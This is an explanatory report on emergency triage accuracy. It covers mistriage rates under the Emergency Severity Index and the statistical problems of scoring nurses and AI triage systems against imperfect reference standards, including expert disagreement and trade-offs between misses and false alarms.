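Much of the two-thirds error rate comes from the less urgent end of the scale. Belfer (2024), in *Risk in the Waiting Room*, reports that 51.5% of the children were at level 3 and 46.5% at level 4, and that 65% of the level 3 visits counted as overtriaged. Those overtriaged visits make up about 33% of all visits. Nearly all the other overtriage, about 25% of visits, must come from level 4, because so few children had any other level. These overtriaged level 4 children, roughly two in five of all those counted as overtriaged, had no resource use in their records, so they belonged at level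 5 under the rules.

Some of the patients counted as overtriaged had probably used a resource that the audit did not count. Kaiser's records did not consistently include specialist consultations or simple procedures such as stitching a cut, so the team left these out of both audits. Under the ESI, a child who needs only stitches for a split chin uses one resource, and level 4 is correct. The audit would count no resources for that child and classify the level 4 rating as overtriage. An editorial published with the study, which MDedge quotes, warned that the missing procedures "may systematically bias the analysis toward overtriage."

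In *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients* (2025), an episode of the podcast Skeptics' Guide to Emergency Medicine, the hosts accept that ESI levels are often wrong for children but doubt the reported rate. They ask whether clinicians outside the panel would agree with its definitions, and whether a child at level 4 who belonged at level 5 came to any harm. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage*, the critical treatments and events for children included a lumbar puncture, two doses of the asthma drug albuterol, and suicidal thoughts as the main reason for the visit. Another panel could reasonably have chosen a different list.

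Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* describes a later analysis of the same departments and years. Overtriage was again common, at 58.5% of children, but only 4.3% were undertriaged, down from 7.4% in the earlier analysis. The nurses' decisions were the same, so the drop presumably reflects a change in how the researchers defined or selected cases. Overtriage is also common elsewhere. HealthDay's *Over, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026) reports 57.1% overtriage among children with behavioral health symptoms at 15 US departments.

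### Whether undertriaged patients waited longer

If a wrong triage level matters, it should delay treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, looked for such delays in 5,929 Kaiser patients with one of three conditions. Most had a type of heart attack called STEMI, in which a coronary artery is usually blocked completely. The others had a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) or an aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery).

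Nurses undertriaged 36.7% of these patients according to the computer rules, but only 20.8% of the patients were at level 3 or below. Most of the other undertriaged patients were at level 2 and had a lifesaving measure in the first hour. For heart attacks, this means that faster treatment can make the same triage decision count as an error. A patient at level 2 who reaches the catheterization laboratory, where doctors reopen the artery, after 50 minutes counts as undertriaged. If the same patient gets there after 70 minutes, the treatment falls into the second group and level 2 counts as correct.

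Many of these emergencies were also hard to recognize. Only 46% of the patients with a subarachnoid hemorrhage had headache as a main complaint, and 48% of those with a dissection had chest pain. Nurses assigned triage level 3 to 39% of the hemorrhage patients and 30% of the dissection patients, compared with 16% of the heart attack patients.

The team estimated typical times in minutes after adjusting for age, other illnesses, vital signs, main complaint and several other differences between patients:

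| Condition | Step | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | Head scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | Blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 | 33.3 |
| Subarachnoid hemorrhage | Time in the department | 142.6 | 150.3 | 7.7 |
| Aortic dissection | Chest scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 | 8.9 |
| Aortic dissection | Beta blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 | 17.6 |
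| Aortic dissection | Time in the department | 295 | 359 | 64 |

For heart attacks, the differences were under a minute. Kaiser's triage nurses order an electrocardiogram (ECG) for anyone who might be having a heart attack, usually within five minutes, so the diagnosis does not depend on the nurse assigning the right triage level.

An extra 2.4 minutes before a head scan may not matter, as Sax and colleagues acknowledge, and the 7.7-minute difference in stay could be due to chance. The 33-minute delay applies only to the 54% of hemorrhage patients for whom doctors ordered a blood pressure drug, and doctors are unsure how much early treatment with these drugs helps. The 64 extra minutes for dissection are more worrying, since the death rate from tears near the heart in older studies was 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms began. Undertriage may not have caused the whole delay, however,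 because the vague symptoms that misled the nurse could also have slowed the doctor. Adjusting for the main complaint removes only part of that problem.

A later study, *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2026), covers all the adult visits. It found that undertriaged patients with urgent needs waited eight minutes longer for care than those whose urgency nurses had recognized. Overtriaged patients with minor problems spent 42 minutes longer in the department than other patients with minor problems. Kaiser Permanente reports that the study found no increase in deaths associated with undertriage. That is reassuring, but undertriaged patients probably look less ill on arrival, and some may be less ill. Belfer suspects that a second nurse often catches the mistake, because in many departments a different nurse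 takes over after triage and will fetch a doctor for anyone who looks sick.

Two of the 2025 study's researchers also retested the computer's labels by reading 50 charts with the labels hidden. They agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correctly triaged" labels but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Many of the rejected labels belonged to patients whom nurses had rightly put at level 1 but who left the department before critical treatment began. Some had a heart attack that the ambulance crew had already diagnosed, and went almost directly to the catheterization laboratory.

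The 50 charts do not show that half of the overtriage in the large 2023 adult audit is false, because they probably included very few overtriaged patients. Only 118 patients in the follow-up study, about 2%, had the "overtriaged" label. Those patients also differed from the typical overtriaged adult in the audit, who was at level 2 or 3 and needed one type of resource or none. About a quarter of the overtriaged adults in the audit, or 7% of all visits, were at level 2 or 3 and went home without using any resource. This group is the audit's firmest evidence of overtriage, although the missing procedures and consultations affect it too.

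### A physician's verdict at the end of the visit

*Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) checked nurses' triage against doctors' judgment rather than computer rules. At a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, emergency physicians entered their own ESI level for every patient at the end of the visit, for administrative reasons and with full knowledge of what had happened. The study compared those levels with the nurses' original ones for 96,071 adult visits. It merged levels 1 and 2 into a high tier and levels 4 and 5 into a low tier, so that only errors likely to change a patient's care would count.

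| Tier the nurse chose | Share of visits | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (levels 1 and 2) | 18.3% | not possible | 8.7% |
| Moderate (level 3) | 49.1% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| Low (levels 4 and 5) | 32.5% | 18.4% | not possible |

Overall, the nurses and physicians disagreed on 17.1% of visits. The rates in the table work out to about 9% undertriage and 8% overtriage among all patients. The nurses had placed between 15% and 35% of the physicians' high-tier patients in a lower tier. The range is wide because Hinson and colleagues do not separate the patients whom nurses placed in the low tier but who belonged in the high tier from those who belonged in the middle.

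The nurses had passed ESI examinations and took refresher training every year, so Hinson and colleagues expect more errors at hospitals with less training. They also found that the odds of undertriage to the middle tier were nearly three times as high when the nurse had not recorded an oxygen level, one of the checks at decision point D.

Hinson and colleagues support the physicians' levels by pointing out that undertriaged patients were more likely to be admitted to hospital, need intensive care or die. This is weak support because the physicians already knew those outcomes when they chose a level. The study also does not describe hiding the nurse's level from the physician. A physician who saw it and had no strong reason to disagree might have entered the same level, which would make the nurses look more accurate.

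### Differences between hospitals

Across Kaiser's 21 departments, undertriage rates varied threefold and overtriage rates varied two and a half times. The departments all belonged to the same organization, used the same version of the ESI, and had their errors counted by the same rules. Sax and colleagues see the variation as a reason to standardize triage.

Some of that variation may come from physicians rather than nurses. Emergency physicians can differ twofold in how many tests they order and how many patients they admit, and under these rules, whether a nurse's triage counts as correct depends on what the physician orders. If two hospitals have equally skilled nurses but the doctors at one order more tests, more of that hospital's level 3 patients will reach two types of resource and count as correctly triaged, while more of its level 4 patients will exceed the limit and count as undertriaged.

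Belfer reports that mistriage among children was not consistently lower at hospitals that saw more children or had more pediatric resources. But in the Swiss written test, nurses at the larger hospitals did better with the sickest cases. The preparation of Kaiser's triage nurses ranged from four hours of training to at least a year of emergency experience, but the SGEM notes that the study does not break down its results by experience or by hospital.

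Differences between health systems are larger still. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 418,025 emergency visits at an academic hospital in Boston between 2011 and 2019. Nurses there gave level 3, 4 or 5 to 12.4% of the adults who died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours. The closest comparable figure from Kaiser is 34.1%. This gap does not measure skill, because the two studies define critical illness differently and Boston's nurses put 39% of all their patients at level 1 or 2, compared with 18% at Kaiser. A department that rates more patients as urgent will miss fewer emergencies, even if its nurses are no better at distinguishing urgent patients from the rest.

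### Why written cases and records point in opposite directions

Nurses in the Swiss written test undertriaged about twice as many cases as they overtriaged. In the Kaiser audit of adults, almost nine patients were overtriaged for every one undertriaged. The two results would lead readers to opposite conclusions about whether nurses should be more or less cautious.

Much of the difference comes from the large share of emergencies in the Swiss test, because errors on emergencies are mostly undertriage and errors on minor problems are mostly overtriage. If the Swiss nurses had the same error rates with the Vancouver hospital's mix of patients, they would undertriage about 15% of patients, as calculated earlier, and overtriage 18%.

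Much of the remaining difference comes from how an error is defined. The answer key to a written test gives level 2 to a patient who might be in danger, while the Kaiser rules are based only on what the patient turned out to need. For example, a nurse might give level 3 to a man with sudden weakness in one arm, which could be a stroke. This would be undertriage in a written test, but overtriage in the Kaiser records if the cause proved to be a migraine and he needed only a scan.

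The Brazilian results fit this explanation. The excess of overtriage disappeared when a physician, rather than a computer counting resources, judged the level. The hospital, the training and the merged tiers also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nurses' caution probably also adds to overtriage. The Kaiser researchers suggest it as one reason nurses rate children with fevers, minor injuries or breathing trouble as more urgent than they prove to be.

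### What the records leave out

Researchers judge a triage level by the care the patient later received, but the level itself influences that care. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that physicians consider the level when they decide on tests and hospital admission. A patient whom the nurse overtriages to level 3 may get a second test partly because of that level, which then makes the level look correct. A patient at level 5 may go to an area for minor problems, where staff do less testing and are less likely to find a serious illness. In both cases researchers miss the error. But when a patient gets worse in the waiting room, the later treatment makes a reasonable first decision look like undertriage. The Kaiser team recorded when each treatment happened, but acknowledges that this cannot fully account for unexpected deterioration.

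The Kaiser audits left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them, some of whom may have waited too long because they were assigned the wrong triage level. They also left out visits with no recorded ESI level. In Boston, only 1.5% of visits by adults under 65 had no recorded level, but those visits accounted for 14.5% of the deaths and early intensive care admissions in that age group. Staff probably rushed many of these patients past the triage desk because they were obviously ill. Leaving them out removes some of the easiest emergencies to recognize and makes human triage look less sensitive than it is.

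The largest limitation is hindsight. Sax and colleagues compared each nurse's choice with the level the patient would have received if everyone had known the patient's exact needs on arrival. Even a nurse who made the best possible use of the information at the desk would have a substantial error rate by that measure, and none of these audits estimates that rate. An AI system scored the same way would also be marked wrong for errors that nobody at the desk could have avoided. Researchers can fairly compare its score with the nurses' score on the same patients, but neither score shows how many errors were preventable.

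All the Kaiser audits cover visits triaged under version 4 of the ESI. Version 5, released in 2023, has clearer wording at the decision points and a new examination for nurses. Sax and colleagues warn that their adult results do not apply to version 5, and both the adult and pediatric audits call for studies of it. The 2026 analysis uses visits from 2016 to 2020, so it cannot show whether the changes reduced mistriage.

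## Finding the right answer when experts disagree

The error rates for nurses came from an answer key in Switzerland, a computer's rules in California and physicians' verdicts in Brazil, and any of these can be wrong. A study of broken wrists can use an X-ray as its reference standard, but *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* acknowledges that there is no gold standard for urgency. Researchers use substitutes, and the choice of substitute affects how good both clinicians and AI systems look.

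### What studies treat as correct

| Reference standard | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The case writers knew the right level | Other experts may dispute the key |
| The triage nurse's recorded level | The nurse was right | An AI system can match the nurse but never do better |
| Majority vote of experts | Individual errors cancel out | Experts with the same training make the same mistakes |
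| Discussion until experts agree | The best argument wins | A confident member may sway the rest |
| The patient's later course | Urgent patients have worse outcomes | Treatment changes the outcome, and some urgent problems end well |
| A range of acceptable levels | Every level in the range is defensible | A wide range hides errors |

*Challenges in evaluating the accuracy of AI-containing digital triage systems* (Ilicki, 2022) reviewed six studies of AI tools that patients use themselves. Clinicians decided the correct answers in all six, but by very different methods. For one chatbot, the developer's own specialists set the answers. In a Swedish study, five general practitioners (GPs) read 276 real medical histories and voted on whether each patient urgently needed a physical examination. The algorithm matched the majority for 74% of the nonurgent cases but only 42% of the urgent ones.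 The GPs did not always agree, so another five GPs might have called some of the missed cases nonurgent.

Other AI studies treat the level the triage nurse recorded as the right answer, because hospital databases already contain it. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) does this with visits to a Boston hospital. This method counts the nurse as right about every patient, so the study cannot show that an AI system is better than the nurse. In Porto Alegre, physicians thought that nurses had undertriaged about 9% of patients and overtriaged about 8%. If the physicians were right, an AI system that chose the correct level for every patient would be scored as overtriaging about 9% and undertriaging about 8%. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) states that it tests whether small language models can reproduce routine triage decisions, not whether those decisions were correct.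 Its "undertriage rate" is therefore how often a model chose a less urgent level than the nurse did.

Studies that judge triage by what later happened to the patient most often use hospital admission. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a meta-analysis, counted 47 studies that used it, 13 that used intensive care admission, and 12 that used death in the emergency department. Only nine used expert opinion. Outcomes such as admission and death reflect how ill patients are more than how urgently they need care, so they can favor one triage method over another. Early warning scores, which add up abnormal vital signs, are designed to predict poor outcomes, so they may do better when judged against outcomes than against an expert panel's view of urgency, as *Comparing complaint-based triage scales* points out. An AI model trained to predict intensive care admission would have the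 same advantage over nurses, who were trying to judge urgency.

Combining several measures helps when experts disagree, though the resulting standard is still a proxy for urgency. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* used a three-category standard that experts had built from several items, because no single item cleanly separates urgent patients from the rest. *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* counted children with abnormal vital signs among the most urgent, because too few children die in emergency departments for deaths to be a useful measure.

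Some researchers count more than one triage level as correct. Ilicki describes a test of the Babylon chatbot in which a senior doctor set a range of acceptable recommendations for each of 100 written cases, and the chatbot fell within the range 90% of the time. Researchers who tested ChatGPT Health also accepted either of two neighboring levels for some cases. Accepting two levels is fairer when the evidence supports both, but it makes the test easier. On a four-level scale, a random guess is right 25% of the time if one level counts as correct and 50% of the time if two do.

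*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a test of AI advice on how soon to seek care, built using both a panel and ranges. Five emergency physicians rated each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They could also mark two neighboring levels as equally defensible. Even with that option, they disagreed so much on 217 of 667 cases that the researchers put them into a separate "ambiguous" set. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.04 for the ambiguous cases, barely better than chance, and 0.86 for the rest. Part of this gap arises because the researchers sorted the cases by how well the physicians agreed.

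Researchers sometimes settle disputes like these through discussion, or by asking another expert to decide. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an expert's decision is just one more opinion, since a different expert might have decided otherwise. Results from AcuityBench support this, as a physician who reviewed 20 of its most disputed cases agreed with the panel's middle rating on only six.

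### What a panel's mistakes do to the score

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department and 100 of them truly have an emergency. An expert panel labels every patient with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is good by the standards of most triage research.

| | Panel says emergency | Panel says not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emergency | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not an emergency | 45 | 855 | 900 |
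| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A perfect triager flags exactly the 100 true emergencies. The panel labeled 135 patients as emergencies, but only 90 of them are true emergencies. Scored against the panel's labels, the perfect triager appears to catch 90 of 135 emergencies, or 67%, and to raise ten false alarms.

A triager who is only as accurate as the panel, and makes mistakes independently of it, would flag about 83 of the panel's 135 emergencies, or 62%, which is hardly worse than the perfect triager's score. A triager who makes exactly the same mistakes as the panel would score 100%. An AI system trained on the decisions of similar clinicians could also score higher by sharing the panel's mistakes, and so could a nurse who trained at the panel's hospital.

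The distortion is largest when emergencies are rare, because even a small error rate among the many other patients produces many false emergency labels. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had emergencies, the same panel would label 475 patients as emergencies, and the perfect triager would flag 450 of those 475, or 95%. A panel that is good enough for a set of written cases where half are emergencies may therefore be a poor standard for ordinary patients.

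### Scoring raters against a panel they belong to

Researchers often compare an AI system with the clinicians on the panel that set the answers. This gives the clinicians an advantage, because each of them helped decide what was correct.

The advantage is easiest to see when raters are only guessing. Three raters answer a yes/no question by tossing coins, and the majority answer counts as the truth. For any one rater, the other two disagree half the time, and that rater's vote then decides the majority. When the other two agree, the rater matches them half the time. Each rater therefore matches the majority 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the time, while someone outside the panel who also tosses a coin matches it 50% of the time. On a panel of five, each member would still match the majority 69% of the time.

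The effect is smaller when the raters have some skill, but it doesn't disappear. In the next example, three clinicians and an AI system each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently:

| Comparison | How often the answers match |
|---|---|
| A clinician and the panel majority, including that clinician's own vote | 84% |
| The AI system and the same majority | 74% |
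| One clinician and another clinician | 68% |

All four are equally accurate, but a researcher could use the first two rows to argue that the AI system is worse than the clinicians, or the last two to argue that it is better. The mistake in the last two rows is easy to make with real data. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree more with the majority of human raters than with individual ones.

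The remedy is leave-one-out scoring, which scores each clinician against only the others and scores the AI system against those same people. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) applied this method to 78 cases that three dermatologists had diagnosed. They held out each dermatologist in turn and combined the other two's diagnoses into a reference, then graded the held-out dermatologist and each AI model against it, allowing the same number of diagnoses.

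On the strictest measure, a dermatologist's first choice matched the combined first choice of two colleagues 28.6% of the time. The figure for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was 29.1%. On the loosest measure, which asked only whether any diagnosis overlapped, the dermatologists scored 74.4% and the model 68.4%. Without the dermatologists' scores for comparison, a 29% match would look terrible for an AI system. However, the 78 cases were harder than average, because Dolphin and Knowles could use only cases where they could work out which dermatologist had given which diagnosis.

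A related method replaces one clinician on the panel with the AI system and checks what changes. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI system can replace a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the test to data in which different people rated different cases. It supports the replacement if the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human one. About 100 cases are often enough, and language models passed in about half of the real-world comparisons.

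Better agreement does not prove better triage, though. When Linzmayer and colleagues replaced one physician at a time with GPT-5-mini on their ambiguous cases, the panel's alpha rose from 0.04 to 0.14. A model could raise alpha by choosing middle triage levels that are never far from anyone's answer.

Letting the AI system influence which answers experts check also distorts the score. In discrepant analysis, researchers accept every answer on which the new test and the original reference agree, and ask an arbiter to settle the rest. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives formulas for the result. In the 1,000-patient example, a system that flags patients by tossing a coin would catch half of the panel's emergencies. If an arbiter as accurate as the panel, whose mistakes were independent of the panel's, then settled the disagreements, the system's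 apparent sensitivity would rise to 69%. This happens because the arbiter sometimes sides with the system against the panel, but nobody checks the cases where the system agreed with the panel by luck.

### Keeping disagreement in the score

A researcher can record the spread of expert opinions instead of choosing one. If three of five physicians choose the emergency department and two choose an appointment within 48 hours, the label becomes 60% emergency department and 40% appointment. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends such labels for endometriosis, a condition in which scans, surgery and tissue samples often point to different answers. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns that giving each case a single label favors models that match the label over models that express realistic uncertainty.

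Linzmayer and colleagues asked each of 12 models about every ambiguous case five times and compared the spread of answers with the physicians' spread. The models' answers generally varied less, and no model came close to matching the physicians' spread. This is not obviously a fault. Five answers from one model are more like repeated answers from one physician than answers from five different physicians, and patients might reasonably prefer a triager who gives the same advice every time.

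In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues at Google took the idea further in dermatology. They examined a task in which AI models chose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. Several dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses for each case in order of likelihood. Earlier evaluations had reduced these lists to one correct diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues instead generated many versions of the truth consistent with the lists, scored the models against each, and averaged the scores.

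For one photograph, six dermatologists' lists of diagnoses left it unclear whether the top diagnosis was a hemangioma, usually a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One AI model's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, so it would get full marks if the single correct label were hemangioma and none if it were melanoma. Under the new method, it scored 0.52 or 0.70, depending on which statistical model was used to turn the lists into probabilities.

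The top diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's overall accuracy could vary by up to four percentage points depending on which version of the correct answers it was scored against, which is enough to reverse a close comparison. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk, which is closer to triage, made the right answer clearer on average, but many cases stayed uncertain.

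Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires researchers to choose a number for how much they trust the dermatologists, and that the models' accuracy falls as that number falls. The method also has trouble distinguishing an ambiguous photograph from a clear one that the dermatologists labeled carelessly.

Elangovan and colleagues propose a simpler method, reporting results separately for cases with high and low expert agreement. They reason that if three of five experts chose the majority answer, another expert of the same kind has about a 60% chance of choosing it too. On a yes/no question, that is only slightly better than a coin toss, so a test made up of such cases can barely distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

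One study tested three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using answers set by five other radiologists. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five agreed almost completely, and 63% where the five had split three to two. On one task, spotting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists' F1 score (a combined measure of missed findings and false alarms) fell from 0.98 on the clear X-rays to 0.72 on the disputed ones. Four AI models stayed at about 0.76 on both, so they were far behind the radiologists on the clear X-rays but appeared slightly better on the disputed ones. Similarly, if AI and clinicians tie overall in triage, the AI could still be far behind on the patients whose urgency nobody disputes.

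### Estimating accuracy without a known answer

Latent-class methods estimate the unknown correct answer for each patient together with each clinician's error rates. Dawid and Skene proposed a widely used version in 1979. It gives each clinician a table of error rates, such as how often that person assigns level 3 to a true level 2 patient. The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each patient, often the majority vote, and estimates the clinicians' tables from those answers. It then uses the tables to revise the answers, giving more weight to clinicians who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

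Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with only two raters and a yes/no question. If the raters make their errors independently, the share of patients whom both call an emergency is

both say yes = p × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where p is the share of true emergencies and Se and Sp are each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Similar formulas give the other combinations of answers. One group of patients yields three independent proportions, too few to solve for five unknowns. A second group with a different share of emergencies, such as patients from another hospital, adds three more proportions but only one more unknown. That makes six of each, provided the raters are equally accurate in both groups.

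The assumption that raters err independently is doubtful in triage. In the Swiss test, 68 of 69 nurses rejected the official level for a patient with chronic lung disease. A latent-class analysis of their answers would classify the 68 as right, even if they had all made a dangerous mistake. A heart attack without chest pain can mislead every rater, but a table of average error rates treats all heart attacks as equally hard to recognize. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) used such a table to simulate dermatologists' opinions, and acknowledges that ignoring differences between individual images is a deliberate simplification.

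Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, compare an AI system with human raters when nobody knows the right answers. They calculate the highest accuracy the raters could have and the lowest the system could have. If the system's minimum is above the raters' maximum, the system is more accurate than the average rater.

The maximum accuracy for human triage can be calculated from how often nurses agree. Suppose two nurses are each right with probability *a*, and each is at least as likely to be right when the other is. Both are then right at least *a*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *a*² is at most their rate of agreement, and *a* is at most the square root of that rate. The pairs of nurses in Vancouver chose the same level for 74% of patients. Since √0.74 is about 0.86, nurses like them would be right at most 86% of the time on average.

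The AI system's accuracy is at least the rate at which it matches the majority of the human raters, but only if the system is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake when the majority is wrong. A system that matched the majority of a panel of such nurses on 92% of patients would then be more accurate than the average nurse. Because of random variation, the formulas in Xu and colleagues give about 89% confidence in that conclusion with 1,000 patients.

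Using this method, Xu and colleagues found that several language models were very probably better than the average human rater at tasks such as judging a text's sentiment. The condition about repeated mistakes is harder to accept in triage, where an AI system may have learned from the same textbooks and records as the panel. The method also counts all errors equally, so a system could pass while missing more heart attacks than the nurses.

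### Missing information and tolerance for risk

How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the causes in physician ratings from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems answer health questions. For each case, physicians judged whether an AI response met a written criterion, such as advising emergency care. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments on 29,511 cases. They disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

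Differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. This remainder includes real differences between good and bad responses, although Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as inconsistent judgment. Their published disagreement rate implies that the real differences make up roughly a quarter of the remainder.

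Missing information made disagreement much more common. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases in which the question was ambiguous or left out something important, compared with 13.2% of the cases with no such uncertainty. When the medical evidence was uncertain but nothing was missing from the question, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%, possibly because physicians can agree that a good response should admit uncertainty. A triage nurse must choose one level, so medical uncertainty may cause more disagreement in triage than it did here.

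Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement from case to case. Most cases had just two raters, and no physician rated the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

Two clinicians can also have the same information, interpret it the same way and still choose different triage levels. Suppose a 45-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt slightly tight since yesterday. One doctor would send him to the emergency department and another would have him see a GP tomorrow. They may disagree because the first is imagining a smoker whose father died young and the second is imagining someone who spent the weekend moving furniture, in which case a few more questions would settle it. But they may both put the chance of a heart attack at 2% and disagree about whether that is too high to wait. An electrocardiogram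 and a blood test might resolve this disagreement by changing the estimate, but neither is available to the chatbot.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) used a design that can help separate these causes. Human raters saw each case in stages and could either commit to an ESI level or wait for more information. A rater who waits is showing that they need more information. If two raters commit to different levels at the same stage, missing information is a less likely explanation for their disagreement.

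Linzmayer and colleagues had the model GPT-5.4 read physicians' ratings of 20 of the most disputed AcuityBench cases, describe what each disagreement was about, and choose an acuity level. The reviewing physician rated every description at least 4 out of 5 but agreed with the chosen level in only ten cases. This was one physician's view of 20 cases, but it suggests that experts can agree on what is uncertain about a patient and still disagree about what to do.

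Ilicki argues that people cannot agree on correct triage until they agree on how much risk to accept and how much care to use to reduce it. A majority vote does not solve this, because it records the panel's most common attitude to risk as if it were a medical fact. A panel of emergency physicians and a panel of GPs could agree on every patient's chance of serious illness and still choose different levels of care. The same cautious AI system would then be overtriaging by one panel's standard and correct by the other's. Researchers could reveal this difference by asking each panel member separately how likely the patient is to have something dangerous and what level of care that likelihood justifies.

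## Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

A cautious triager, whether a clinician or an AI system, misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms by flagging patients who turn out not to have an emergency. A triager that flagged everybody would miss no emergencies, so a lower miss rate alone does not show better triage.

Overall accuracy is no better a guide. If 20 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, a triager who flags nobody is right about the other 980, an accuracy of 98%.

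### The price of one fewer miss

In the Kaiser audit of adults, nurses had a sensitivity of 65.9% for critically ill patients, and Sax and colleagues put their specificity at 83.4%. Suppose an invented AI system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70%. Among 1,000 patients, 20 of them with an emergency, the two would do as follows:

| | Nurses | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 6.8 | 4.0 |
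| False alarms | 162.7 | 294.0 |
| Patients classified correctly | 83% | 70% |

The AI system misses about 2.8 fewer emergencies than the nurses but raises about 131 more false alarms, or about 47 for each miss it avoids. It is better at triage only if missing one emergency is worse than raising about 47 false alarms. The nurses score higher in the bottom row because overall accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which few people would accept.

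The general formula is

expected cost per patient = p × (1 − Se) × M + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × F

where p is the share of patients with an emergency, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, M is the cost of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm. The more sensitive triager has the lower expected cost when

M ÷ F > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (increase in false-alarm rate ÷ increase in sensitivity)

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.98 ÷ 0.02) × (0.134 ÷ 0.141), or about 47. The first factor grows quickly as emergencies become rarer:

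| Emergencies per 1,000 patients | Misses avoided | Extra false alarms | False alarms per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.1 | 121 | 9 |
| 30 (about the share at Kaiser) | 4.2 | 130 | 31 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 131 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 134 | 474 |

The AI system has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. A hospital where one patient in ten has an emergency might adopt it, while a service whose users are mostly well might find it far too cautious.

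M is also hard to estimate, because some misses do far more harm than others. It should be the average harm from the misses the AI system would avoid, and if those are mostly the milder ones, 47 false alarms is a lot to accept in exchange.

### A point and a curve

The comparison is easier to see on a plot with the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. The nurses are a single point, with a false-alarm rate of 16.6% and a sensitivity of 65.9%. Many AI systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, and their users choose the cutoff above which a patient counts as an emergency. Lowering the cutoff moves the system's point up and to the right. The points for all the cutoffs form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

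If the AI system's ROC curve passes above the nurses' point, some cutoff gives the same number of false alarms with fewer misses. At that cutoff, the AI system is better no matter how one weighs the two errors. Comparing sensitivities at equal false-alarm rates is therefore fairer than comparing them at the cutoffs the developers chose.

The invented system's published point, 80% sensitivity with 30% false alarms, does not reveal the rest of its curve. One simple assumption is that moving the cutoff leaves the odds ratio unchanged. The system's odds of flagging an emergency are 80 to 20, or 4, and its odds of flagging anyone else are 30 to 70, or 0.43, so the ratio is about 9.3. Holding that ratio fixed gives these points:

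| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity of the AI system |
|---|---|
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 16.6% (the nurses' rate) | 65% |
| 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% |

At the nurses' false-alarm rate, the system would catch 65% of emergencies, compared with 65.9% for the nurses. Its apparent advantage of 14 percentage points came entirely from flagging more people. A department that wanted to catch those extra emergencies could have asked its nurses to be more cautious instead.

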